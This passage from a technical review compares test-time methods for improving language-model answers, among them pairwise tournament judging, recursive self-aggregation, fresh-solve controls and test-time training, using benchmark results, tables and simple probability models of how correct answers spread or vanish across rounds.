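V1-Infer made 64 calls per problem, including the 16 that wrote the candidates, while RSA made 160. The difference is even larger in the prompts, which contained 96 programs in total for V1-Infer, two per comparison, and 576 full solutions for RSA.

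The number of tokens the model writes is less certain. A judge only has to output two ratings, but it reasons first, and tracing a program through test cases can take as many tokens as writing the program. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, pairwise judging took more output tokens than writing the programs. V1-Infer probably uses less compute than RSA by any measure, but the ratio of 64 to 160 doesn't show how much less.

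The benchmark was also small, with only 131 LiveCodeBench-v6 problems, so V1-Infer's score of 76% has a 95% interval of about seven points either way. Venkatraman and colleagues' own LiveCodeBench score for RSA can't be compared with it, because they used a different model and 1,055 problems.

RSA returns a random answer from its last pool, so the comparison tests selection against rewriting with no final selection. A developer could get better answers from rewriting by running a tournament on the last pool.

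The case is much weaker for mathematics, because Singh and colleagues established V1-Infer's advantage over RSA only for programming. Their appendix extends the comparison to an older set of LiveCodeBench problems and to smaller pools, but not to mathematics. For mathematics, they compare V1-Infer with pointwise scoring but not with voting, which came second only to RSA on AIME-2025 in Venkatraman and colleagues' table.

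### Comparing and rewriting together

RSA can also use pairwise comparisons to choose which candidates to aggregate. Singh and colleagues tested this on AIME-2025 with a pool of 16 candidates and groups of four. After every two rounds of aggregation, the model compared the candidates in pairs and kept the eight it judged best. RSA then drew its next 16 groups from those eight, and aggregating each group into one answer brought the pool back to 16.

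This hybrid reached 90% early in the run and levelled off at 93.3%, or 28 problems out of 30. Plain RSA reached a similar accuracy but took longer. Pruning by the less reliable pointwise scores made RSA slower than not pruning at all.

Pruning can help by including a correct candidate in more aggregations. Suppose one of the 16 candidates is correct and survives a cut to eight. A random group of four survivors includes it half the time, so on average it appears in eight of the next 16 aggregations, compared with four without pruning. If the model never finds the answer from wrong candidates alone, the correct answer tends to spread when more than 1/8 of the aggregations that include it succeed. In plain RSA, the threshold is 1/4. But if the judge removes the only correct candidate, the model has to find the answer again.

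OpenDeepThink, built by Zhou's team, combines the two steps more closely. It starts with 20 candidates, compares each with four others, and ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model. It discards the worst quarter, rewrites the rest using criticisms from the comparisons, and also keeps unchanged copies of the best quarter. After three rounds, it uses a final set of 100 comparisons to pick the answer.

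On the 64 hard programming problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11% with a single answer, 23% by choosing from the first pool of answers, and 50% with the full procedure. After rewriting, a random member of the pool was right 36% of the time, so rewriting added 25 points and the final selection added 14. The first pool already contained a correct program for 50% of the problems, so a perfect judge could have reached the same score without rewriting. Rewriting mostly helped by making correct programs common enough for an imperfect judge to find.

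The same procedure lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked answer on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds, while a vote over the same pools improved by 3.1 points. The top-ranked answer's accuracy rose from 56% to 61% in mathematics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, which had only eight questions. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method depends on how well the model can judge the subject.

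### Training one model to solve and judge

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to write programs and compare them at the same time. The model received a reward for each program that passed its tests, and for rating programs close to their true value (10 for a correct program, 1 for a wrong one). Ratings in the middle of the scale received no reward, because the model otherwise learned to give every program a safe middling score. Each pair had to include a correct program so that the model could not learn to write empty programs that were easy to reject. With V1-Infer choosing the answer, this model beat one trained only to write programs by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench-v5 and, according to their slides, by 8.9 on CodeContests. Its single answers also improved, by 2.9 and 8.7 points, even though half of each problem's training samples were used for judging. Like trained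 aggregation, this method still needs a verifier during training.

### Finer ratings

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves the ratings themselves. Before a model writes a rating, it computes a probability for each possible rating. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one, while this method averages them all, weighted by probability. If the model gives 60% to a rating of 18 and 40% to 17, the score is 17.6. Two candidates then almost never tie, whereas ordinary ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

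One task was to speed up a database query without changing its output. Two attempts produced faster queries, but only one had properly checked the output. An ordinary judge using a scale of 1 to 5 scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied the two in the other 88. Breaking the ties by coin flip would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging over the same scale was right 69 times, and averaging over a 20-level scale was right 77 times. The method also averages repeated judgements and uses separate questions about the task's requirements, the output and signs of errors.

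With five attempts per task, this judging raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%, with coverage at 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices scored 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for always using Opus. The judge in both tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written none of the candidates, so these results are for an external verifier, though a cheap and fairly weak one. *V1* also reports in its conference abstract that most of the gain from pairwise comparison remains when the judge is smaller than the model writing the answers.

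Kwok and colleagues compared their method directly with V1-Infer on three benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

| Method | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Pointwise scoring | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| V1-Infer | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

The newer method used two comparisons per candidate and V1-Infer three. Its lead is small, while both are well ahead of a single answer.

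The tournament format seems to matter less than the judge. With 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench V2, a single answer scored 52.64%. V1-Infer's tournament reached 65.62% with 4,200 comparisons in total, Kwok's own format reached 66.17% with 4,723, and comparing every pair reached 67.42% with 13,111. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) ranked 50 items by three formulas, one of them a plain count of wins, and similarly found that accuracy depended on the quality of the comparisons and was nearly the same with each formula.

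### Comparing one aspect at a time

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) introduces APT, a knockout tournament in which five judges vote on each match. Each judge compares the answers on only one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. It sees every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position. If its two verdicts disagree, a coin flip decides its vote.

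Most of their experiments used a smaller model as the judge, but one used the same model to write and judge eight candidates per problem. In the table's approval method, the judge considers the same aspects but sees one candidate at a time. The chess task is to name a legal square that completes a move.

| Model | Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Voting | 88.00 | 37.63 | 8.00 | 62.67 |
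| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Approval | 84.67 | 32.26 | 10.33 | 62.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | APT | 90.00 | 38.71 | 13.33 | 73.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | Voting | 53.33 | 25.81 | 10.00 | 43.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | Approval | 57.33 | 29.03 | 10.67 | 49.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | APT | 64.67 | 35.48 | 11.33 | 53.33 |

APT beats both alternatives in every comparison in the table. With Gemini, it solves only three more math problems than voting out of 150 on AIME, and one more out of 93 on HMMT. The chess gains are larger, probably because votes can split among several legal squares.

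Another test by Guan and Du weakens the general claim for pairwise comparison. They replaced the five aspects with five votes on which solution was better. With GPT-5.2's answers to AIME problems, this plain pairwise judging scored 69.33%, compared with 78.00% for one-at-a-time approval and 82.67% for APT. Across two generators and five tasks, it scored lower than approval in nine of ten cases. The judge in V1-Infer gives ratings and is told to trace test cases, so this result doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues' measurements. But it does show that seeing two candidates together doesn't guarantee good judgement, and that asking specific questions can matter more.

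Even APT's judges make mistakes. When they compared a correct and an incorrect answer by GPT-5.2 on HMMT, they chose the correct one 82.9% of the time. A lone correct candidate among eight has to win three matches, so at that rate it would win the tournament about 57% of the time. Most failures on that benchmark, though, came from having no correct answer to choose. With 16 candidates, this happened on 57.0% of problems, while APT passed over a correct answer on 1.1%.

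### The number of calls

The table shows the number of model calls for one problem, including those that generate the first candidates. The last column shows the fewest calls that must run one after another.

| Method | First candidates | Calls | Solutions read | Sequential calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT, five aspects | 8 | 78 | 140 | 4 |
| V1-Infer, 48 comparisons | 16 | 64 | 96 | 7 |
| RSA, ten pools | 16 | 160 | 576 | 10 |
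| OpenDeepThink | 20 | 285 | 485 | 8 |

APT makes more calls than V1-Infer, although it starts with half as many candidates, because each of its seven matches takes ten judgements. LLM-as-a-Verifier can make even more calls. Its default settings repeat each comparison eight times on each of three criteria, so one comparison in its results can involve 24 separate judgements.

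## Does reading earlier answers help more than solving the problem again?

A model that reads several candidate solutions and then writes a correct one may have copied a candidate that was already right, or combined good steps from candidates that all reached wrong answers. It may also have solved the problem from scratch, in which case it would have succeeded without seeing the candidates.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether the model is selecting among earlier answers, solving the problem again, or recombining parts of those answers. Only recombination gives RSA an advantage over methods that use less computation. If the model mostly selects, a vote or a tournament could do the same job, and if it mostly solves the problem again, the long prompts are wasted.

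When every candidate is wrong, there is no correct answer to select. A model that still answers correctly may have combined parts of several candidates, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem from scratch, as GPT-OSS-120B may have done in Chen and colleagues' test. Measuring what the candidates add requires comparing aggregation with a fresh solve, in which the same model makes a new attempt and sees only the problem.

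### The fresh-solve control

Farmanfarmaian (2026) ran this comparison in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in most of the RSA experiments. The model wrote 24 candidate solutions for each problem in AIME-2025 and HMMT-2025. Farmanfarmaian then built 472 sets of four candidates and sorted the sets by how many candidates were correct. For each set, the model wrote one solution after reading the candidates, one after reading only their final answers, and one from the problem alone. Each had a limit of 16,384 output tokens.

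| Correct candidates in the set | Aggregation | Final answers only | Fresh solve | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 18.6 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 53.9 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

The scores are percentages. Fresh solves score higher in the lower rows because easier problems produce more correct candidates. The proportions of the three kinds of set are artificial, so averaging the rows would not give a realistic overall score.

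When all four candidates were wrong, the model scored 12 points lower after reading them than when it solved the problem again. It still found the right answer 15.5% of the time after reading them, which would have looked like recombination without the fresh-solve control. The loss came from problems the model could sometimes solve. On AIME problems where at least one of the 24 original candidates was correct, aggregation from all-wrong sets scored 33.3% and a fresh solve scored 52.8%. On the equivalent HMMT problems, the scores were 7.7% and 36.5%. Where all 24 candidates were wrong, both methods scored zero on AIME. On HMMT, aggregation succeeded on six of 60 sets and a fresh solve on four, which is far too few successes to show that wrong candidates help with problems the model otherwise can't solve.

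With one correct candidate, aggregation scored 24 points higher than solving the problem again and more than four times as high as voting. The 24-point gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.0755). Farmanfarmaian's test counts the problems on which each method did better and ignores the size of the difference, so even a large average gain may not be significant.

With two or more correct candidates, aggregation clearly beat solving the problem again, but voting scored higher than both and needed no further call to the model. Voting's seven-point lead over aggregation could be due to chance, since voting did better on ten problems and worse on four.

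### Why aggregation can lose on wrong sets and still win overall

A developer doesn't know how many candidates are correct, so what counts is the average over the sets that actually occur. Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, offer a simple way to think about this. They assume that, for a given number of candidates, the accuracy of an aggregation depends only on whether at least one of them is correct. Call it f if one is and g if none is. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each fresh try, reading K candidates beats one more fresh try when

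$$\left(1-(1-p)^K\right) f + (1-p)^K g > p.$$

If p = 0.1 and K = 4, at least one candidate is correct 34% of the time. Even if the model never recovers from an all-wrong set (g = 0), aggregation is then more accurate than solving the problem again once f exceeds 29%. At p = 0.5, f has to exceed 53%. As p approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1/K, which is also the value of f at which a lone correct answer starts to spread through an RSA pool. Farmanfarmaian's 67.2% for a single correct candidate is far above the 25% limit for K = 4, but it is an average, and the rate is probably lower on the hardest problems.

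Venkatraman and colleagues' results fit this account. One round of aggregation scored 13 points higher on AIME-2025 and 9 points higher on HMMT-2025 than a single answer, which is equivalent to solving the problem again. For this model, then, reading candidate answers works better than solving the problem again across an ordinary mix of candidate sets.

Bateni and colleagues found a larger gain with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it two AIME-2025 questions that it seldom solved, along with five of its earlier solutions. Its accuracy was about 40 points higher than when it solved the questions from scratch, after weighting each mix of right and wrong solutions by how often it would occur. When they paired one correct solution with up to 12 wrong ones, accuracy fell as the number of wrong ones grew. Two questions are very little evidence, but they show the same pattern,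 in which the model is good at recognizing a correct solution and wrong ones make it less accurate.

### What the model takes from the candidates

Farmanfarmaian tested whether the small Qwen model can combine information from different candidates. In a constructed task, each answer was the sum of two numbers. One wrong candidate contained the first number and another contained the second. Aggregation scored 76.7%, while solving from scratch and the answers-only prompt both scored 0%. The model can therefore combine information from two wrong candidates when doing so is as easy as addition. It is unknown how often contest solutions can be combined this easily.

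On the real problems, the candidates' reasoning seems to matter less than their answers. With two or more correct candidates, full solutions beat bare answers by 18 points in the main run, but the scoring program took the first valid answer in each response, which was sometimes an intermediate value. Farmanfarmaian generated 1,416 new responses and scored them by both first valid answer and final answer. Under final-answer scoring, the advantage of full solutions with two or more correct candidates was only 0.8 points. Aggregation still differed from a fresh solve, scoring 15.9 points lower with no correct candidate and 24.2 points higher with two or more.

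Aggregation also depends on the candidates' answers when all of them are wrong. In these cases on AIME, aggregation's wrong answers matched one of the candidates' answers 84.5% of the time. Wrong answers from fresh solves, which didn't see the candidates, matched one 37.1% of the time because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

To test whether a displayed answer causes the model to repeat it, Farmanfarmaian moved each wrong candidate's final answer to a separate line and left the reasoning unchanged. Replacing the answer on that line with a different wrong value made the model 6.8 points more likely to output the new value. Hiding the answer did not measurably improve accuracy, perhaps because the reasoning often mentioned it too. Displayed answers influence the model's output in this format, but the effect looks too small to explain the whole loss.

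Much of the harm from wrong candidates evidently comes from a long prompt full of supposed solutions, whatever their content. As a control, Farmanfarmaian replaced the four wrong candidates with solutions of about the same length to other problems. The model scored 12.7% with these off-topic solutions, 17.3% with wrong solutions to the right problem, and 29.1% with none. In the off-topic test, 104 of the 192 wrong outputs repeated an answer to a different problem.

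The token counts suggest how this might happen. When all the candidates were wrong, the model read about 18,700 tokens and wrote 1,700. When it solved the problem from scratch, it read about 220 and wrote 8,300, roughly five times as much. A model given candidates apparently checks and tidies them instead of working out a new solution.

These counts also show that the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. In a separate timing test on the same hardware, the median aggregation took 13.9 seconds and the median fresh solve took 55.8. Aggregation therefore looks considerably better per second of computing time than it does in the table.

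The study is also limited to one small model and a single round of aggregation. Only about 20 of the 55 problems in the all-wrong group had different scores with and without candidates, and the result narrowly passed its significance threshold (0.0236 against 0.025). Farmanfarmaian also cut each candidate off at its first answer. Almost all the originals continued past that point, and judging them by their last answer would have changed about a fifth from right to wrong or the reverse. RSA passes on complete solutions, including any later corrections, so its prompts may be more useful than those in the study.

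### The same control on programs

In theory, a failed attempt should be informative. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) treats the model's first attempts as samples from a prior distribution over solutions, and reflection on their errors as evidence that shifts probability towards better ones. This works only if the reflection finds the error; otherwise, the failed attempt only adds text that the model might copy.

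Small programming models seem mostly to copy the earlier answers they are shown. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave models up to eight more tries at each short Python task they had failed, stopping once a program passed the tests. In one condition, the model got only the original task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong.

The two smaller models solved more tasks when they tried again without seeing their failed program. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of tasks solved reached 74.9% without the failed program and 68.8% with it. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 77.8% and 70.9%. With 7 billion, they were 82.0% and 80.2%, a statistical tie. Showing the model the real test output, with the failing input and the expected result, made no measurable difference compared with only telling it that the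 program had failed.

Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their own failed program, with or without test output, wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. The blind retries also used fewer output tokens in total, so their better results did not come from writing more, unlike those of Farmanfarmaian's fresh solves.

The penalty was smaller for better models, falling from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks on the first try to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma attributes this to a better model's failed program being a better starting point. If this holds beyond small models, the loss on all-wrong sets should fade in stronger ones, but six configurations with at most 7 billion parameters can't establish that.

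Verma found that adding two of the model's own correct solutions from other tasks did no measurable harm, which appears to conflict with the off-topic control. However, these were short programs presented as worked examples. Farmanfarmaian's off-topic solutions filled many thousands of tokens and were presented as attempts at the current problem, so a model had much less reason to ignore them.

### Reasoning models and unfinished attempts

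*ReSolve* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that candidates' reasoning can help. It uses Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reasoning-trained relative of Farmanfarmaian's model. The method samples four candidates and returns the shared answer if all the finished ones agree. Otherwise, the model reads the candidates and writes a new solution, which is added to the pool. It makes at most three such calls.

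Yang and colleagues' method solved 100 of 130 contest problems, compared with 91 for a vote over the same four candidates. When they removed the candidates' reasoning and gave the model only the answers and vote counts, the total fell to 93, even though the model made more calls and wrote more than twice as many tokens in them. No problem was solved only when the reasoning was removed. This conflicts with Farmanfarmaian's rescored result, but the two studies looked at different cases. Yang and colleagues call the model only when candidates disagree or have no answer, and a list of answers gives the least guidance in those cases.

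They also ran a test close to this comparison on an earlier set of 160 problems. For the 58 problems that needed a further call, they compared having the model read the candidate answers with having it start again, under the same output limit. Reading the candidates brought the total to 126 correct out of 160, and starting again brought it to 119. The prompts were also worded differently, so the candidates may not account for the whole difference.

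A problem from that earlier set shows useful reuse of a failed attempt. It asks for a complex root of

$$P(x) = x^4 + 20x^3 + 29x^2 - 666x + 2025.$$

None of the four candidates had reached an answer, so a vote had nothing to count. But one had found that

$$P(x) = (x^2 + 10x - 36)^2 + (x + 27)^2.$$

The model checked this identity and finished the job. A sum of two squares is zero when one term equals i or −i times the other, so one pair of roots satisfies x² + 10x − 36 = i(x + 27). The quadratic formula then gives

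$$x = \frac{-10 + i + \sqrt{243 + 88i}}{2},$$

which has the form the problem asked for.

Here the model continued an unfinished attempt, as it did in its successes in the main test. In that test, the method solved three problems for which none of the four candidates was correct, and in all three the candidates had no final answer. Yang and colleagues state that the model did not repair four completed wrong answers in any of these cases. The method also failed on two problems for which a correct candidate was available.

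Selection also helped more than combining answers in a system for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a judge reading the candidates' reasoning solved seven more tasks than a majority vote, all by choosing minority answers. Letting the judges write their own combined solution added one more. The system's developers saw bigger gains from combining in other runs but published no figures for those in this comparison.

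### Does training teach a model to recombine?

None of the models discussed so far was specially trained to aggregate answers. Hu and colleagues believe that such training produces real recombination of earlier answers. As evidence, they report that PaCoRe got better during training, in both mathematics and programming, at solving problems when every conclusion in its prompt was wrong.

This result has no reported control in which the model solves the problem again without seeing earlier answers. Training rewarded correct solutions, so the model may simply have become better at solving problems unaided, which could also explain its LiveCodeBench gain.

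The training data make this explanation more plausible. PaCoRe's filter kept a mathematics problem only if at least one of its 24 stored responses was correct, so a prompt is all wrong only if the 16 or more responses drawn for it include none of the correct ones. If one stored response is correct, a prompt with 16 responses omits it a third of the time. If four are correct, it omits them all less than 1% of the time. The all-wrong prompts in mathematics therefore came mostly from problems that the starting model solved only once or twice in 24 tries. Modest improvement at solving these problems from scratch would raise the recovery rate without any recombination. Running each saved version of the model on the same problems with no conclusions in the prompt would test this.

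### Learning from the candidates instead of reading them

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for recombination in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*. Their method, TTT-Consolidate, trains the model on the candidates for a couple of seconds instead of putting them in the prompt, then asks for a solution.

The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, whose own weights stay fixed. An inner loop runs for every new problem. It adjusts the adapter weights φ by gradient descent to make the candidate solutions R₁ to R_K more probable given the problem Q, which means reducing

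$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\left(R_{k,t} \mid Q, R_{k,<t}\right),$$

where R_{k,t} is the t-th token of candidate k. The model then writes its solution from the problem alone, with a note that it has memorized the candidates.

On its own, this step would mostly teach the model to repeat wrong solutions. An outer loop, which runs once before the method is used, prevents that. For each of thousands of problems, it runs the inner loop, measures how well the adapted model produces a correct solution written by a much stronger model, and changes the adapter's starting weights to improve that result. From the resulting starting weights, a few steps on flawed solutions lead to a better one. When all the candidates were wrong, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 5.0% on AIME 2026 without the outer loop and 26.7% with the full method.

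Wu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on ten sets of mathematics and science problems, with eight candidate answers per problem. The table gives averages in percent. "Minority" means that at most three of the eight candidates were correct. In extended thinking, the model tries to solve the problem from scratch in a single attempt of up to 16,384 tokens, without seeing any candidates.

| Method | 1.7B, all wrong | 1.7B, minority | 4B, all wrong | 4B, minority |
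|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Prompted aggregation, with thinking | 13 | 26 | 20 | 35 |
| Aggregation trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | 22 | 14 | 33 |
| TTT-Consolidate | 24 | 35 | 41 | 58 |
| Extended thinking | 29 | 29 | 47 | 47 |

TTT-Consolidate does far better than any method that reads the candidates in a prompt. But when all the candidates are wrong, it scores lower than solving the problem again with extended thinking. Wu and colleagues report a gap of 4.9 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger, although their individual benchmark scores give an average gap of about 6 for the larger. Extended thinking also uses much less compute because it doesn't need the eight candidates. A version of TTT-Consolidate with reinforcement learning in the outer loop gained another 4.6 points with the smaller model, which might be enough to match extended thinking.

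Wu and colleagues report that when some candidate answers are correct, TTT-Consolidate scores 7 and 10 points higher than solving the problem again, while ordinary aggregation scores lower. This matches the pattern Farmanfarmaian found, but with a better aggregator.

#### Evidence that the candidates matter

The adapted model benefits from training on wrong candidates. In one set of runs, it scored 22.0% after training on all eight wrong candidates for a problem, 7.5% with no inner loop, and 4.0% after training on candidates for other problems. Training eight separate adapters on one candidate each, then taking a vote, gave 11.7%. Accuracy also rose from 15.2% with two wrong candidates to 26.5% with 16. Solving the problem again can't easily explain these differences, because the problem stays the same and only the candidates change.

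However, the 7.5% figure is not a fair measure of solving the problem again, because the model's adapter was tuned to work after the inner loop and the model answers without extended thinking. Reading the candidates improves this model's results a lot, but not to the level the original model reaches by thinking for longer.

Wu and colleagues also asked three frontier models to judge 100 solutions produced from sets in which every candidate was wrong, and the judges labelled 98 as synthesis. But the question contrasted synthesis with copying one candidate, so the judges could easily have counted a solution that the model worked out independently as synthesis.

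In another test, they took sets in which most candidates were correct and swapped the final answers so that the most common one was wrong, but left the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for prompted aggregation and up to 64 for trained aggregation, but by only 5 to 17 for TTT-Consolidate. Models that read candidates in a prompt evidently rely heavily on the stated answers, as Farmanfarmaian's rescored results also suggest.

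The candidates in this study came from five models, and just over half of the wrong ones came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest. Wu and colleagues assembled an all-wrong set of eight candidates for every problem, including easy ones, so a fresh solve had a much better chance than it would on problems where a model's own eight attempts had all failed. They also ran RSA's procedure with the same amount of computation, but with only two rounds of aggregation and a pool of eight, and it scored 5.4% on all-wrong sets.

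### What would settle it

No published experiment compares RSA with fresh solves over several rounds using equal compute. Such a test could start from one pool of answers and continue it either by aggregation or by new attempts that see only the problem, with the same selection step at the end. The compute for aggregation has to include reading the earlier answers. By Farmanfarmaian's timings, one fresh solve takes about as long as four aggregations, so a round of 16 aggregations should be compared with four fresh solves.

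A test needs several rounds because a useful step may take more than one to reach the candidates that need it, and because repeated aggregation can also trap the pool in a wrong answer. Stronger models need harder problems, perhaps ones they solve 5–50% of the time, because their candidates are rarely all wrong on problems they nearly always solve. A trained aggregator needs to be compared with the same model answering without candidates and with a copy trained for equally long on problems alone.

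The researchers would then have to group the results by how many candidates were correct, and use hundreds of problems so that the group with no correct candidates is large enough. If aggregation beats new attempts in that group, recombination is adding something that new attempts don't. If it beats them only when at least one candidate is correct, the aggregator is mainly selecting among existing answers, and the more relevant comparison is with voting and pairwise tournaments.

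## Do repeated rounds lose correct answers?

Each round of RSA replaces the whole pool with 16 new solutions, so a correct answer survives only if the model reaches it again in at least one of them. Fresh solves don't carry this risk, because they keep every earlier attempt. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where the first pool may contain only one correct candidate.

### How a correct answer disappears

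RSA can lose a lone correct candidate in two ways. First, it draws its groups at random, so it may leave the candidate out of every group. With N = 16, the chance of this in each round is about 1% for K = 4 and 12% for K = 2.

The model may also read the candidate next to three wrong ones and follow the wrong ones. This is much more common. In Farmanfarmaian's test, the small Qwen model answered correctly 67.2% of the time when one of four candidates was correct, so it lost the correct answer in about a third of such prompts. However, several groups usually contain the candidate, and one success is enough to keep its answer alive. Each new solution has a 1/4 chance of drawing on it, so if the model never finds the answer any other way, all 16 new solutions are wrong with probability

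$$(1 - 0.25 \times 0.672)^{16} \approx 0.05.$$

Suppose instead that the model succeeds only 25% of the time after reading the correct candidate. At this threshold, a correct answer neither spreads nor declines on average, but the chance of losing it in the first round alone is 36%.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows that if each generation is a random sample of N members from the one before, it loses on average 1/N of its diversity, and the process ends with one random survivor. RSA would behave this way if the model copied one of its K candidates at random. In that case, a pool of 16 would lose about 44% of its diversity over nine rounds, and a lone correct candidate would eventually take over the pool in one run out of 16 and die out in the rest. RSA does better only to the extent that the model favors correct reasoning.

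### Coverage from round to round

Venkatraman and colleagues measured the coverage of each successive pool. It stayed roughly level on AIME-2025 and HMMT-2025 but fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench. Pass@1 moved towards coverage over the rounds but was limited by it, so the fall on LiveCodeBench lowered the highest pass@1 that later rounds could reach.

Singh and colleagues found the same on LiveCodeBench with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Coverage fell steadily over the rounds. They conclude that RSA often discards or damages correct solutions that differ from the rest. They also note that accuracy after aggregation rarely exceeds the coverage of the first pool, so a good enough judge could have done as well by choosing from that pool.

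The level coverage in mathematics is only limited evidence that correct answers are not lost. Each contest has 30 problems, so a fall of 6–8% would be about two problems. On the 1,055 problems of LiveCodeBench, the same percentage fall is roughly 60 to 85 problems, which is much harder to attribute to noise. Coverage in mathematics can also stay level if the model loses the answer to one problem but finds the answer to another in a later round.

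The two subjects may still differ. Hu and colleagues' starting model largely ignored other programs because they were hard to compare. A lone correct program might be harder to recognize for the same reason, but nobody has tested whether this explains the falling coverage.

Maheswaran and colleagues report that when a single model ran RSA on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, both diversity and coverage fell after the first few rounds. This is weaker evidence because each question has only four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, so some of the lost coverage may have come from lucky guesses that the model was right to drop.

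### When convergence is the aim

Supporters of RSA can reply that a pool is supposed to converge. Venkatraman and colleagues expected diversity to fall as accuracy rose, because aggregation should remove errors and spread good reasoning. Sixteen correct solutions to a problem may look much alike without anything being wrong.

Venkatraman and colleagues measured the diversity of the solution pool on AIME-2025 by having a separate language model turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then taking the average distance between these lists. Diversity rose sharply after the first aggregation and then declined steadily. It ended lower with larger groups, which also gave higher accuracy. The researchers call the measure imperfect, and it can't show whether a pool has converged on a right answer or a wrong one.

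The reply answers complaints about diversity well, but it doesn't address falling coverage. A problem drops out of coverage when its pool loses its last correct answer. Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. Suppose one problem starts with ten correct candidates out of 16 and another starts with one. If RSA raises the first count to 16 and lowers the second to zero, coverage falls from two problems to one. But RSA returns a random member of the last pool, so the expected number of correct answers across the two problems rises from 11/16 to 1.

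This trade-off is good for someone who will accept a single answer without checking it, but bad for a programmer who has tests. That programmer should run the tests on the first pool before aggregating, because they could identify a correct program even if it is the only one there.

### A tipping point

A simple model shows how one procedure can rescue some problems and ruin others. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let x be the share of correct candidates in a very large pool, with K = 4. Suppose that aggregation succeeds with probability 0.01 if none of the four candidates is correct, 0.10 if one is, and 0.80 if at least two are. The share in the next pool is then

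$$x' = 0.01(1-x)^4 + 0.10 \cdot 4x(1-x)^3 + 0.80\left[1-(1-x)^4-4x(1-x)^3\right].$$

If 30% of the pool is correct, a group of four has no correct candidate 24.0% of the time, one 41.2% of the time, and two or more 34.8% of the time. The next share is 0.01 × 0.240 + 0.10 × 0.412 + 0.80 × 0.348, or 32.2%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

| Rounds of aggregation | Starting at 30% | Starting at 15% |
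|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 32.2 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 39.3 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 75.1 | 2.0 |

Pools that start above the tipping point of about 23.5% rise towards 77%, while those that start below it fall towards 2%. Average accuracy over the two problems in the table rises from 22.5% to 38.6%, so a benchmark score would improve. But on the second problem, RSA has nearly eliminated a correct answer that a vote over the first pool might have returned if the wrong answers were scattered.

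Pools are small in practice, so chance strongly affects the outcome. In a pool of 16, the tipping point lies between three and four correct candidates. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, about 25% of runs start below the tipping point, with three or fewer correct candidates. If it solves the problem 15% of the time, about 21% of runs start above it, with four or more, and the number of correct candidates in those runs is likely to grow. Chance in later rounds can also move a pool across the tipping point in either direction.

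The tipping point disappears when the equation uses Farmanfarmaian's measured success rates of 15.5%, 67.2% and 88.7%, and every pool climbs to about 89%. RSA with the same Qwen model reached only 73% on AIME-2025 and 48% on HMMT-2025, so the measured rates must be averages that include problems with much lower rates. In the invented example, raising 0.10 to 0.25 is enough to remove the tipping point. This kind of trap therefore requires a problem where the wrong candidates are so convincing that the model usually passes over a lone correct one.

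Maheswaran and colleagues found that the first pool matters a lot. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 generated it and the weaker Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did the aggregating, the pair scored 88% on AIME-2025, compared with 65% when the roles were reversed. A tipping point would produce this gap, but a better first pool would help even without one.

### Attractors

In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues looked for such traps directly. They treat a run as a series of states, where a state in RSA is a whole pool. A set of states A is an attractor if it meets three conditions:

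1. From any state in A, the next state falls outside A with a probability below ε₀.
2. A larger set of states surrounds A, and from any of them the run will be in A some fixed number of steps later with a probability above 1 − ε₁.
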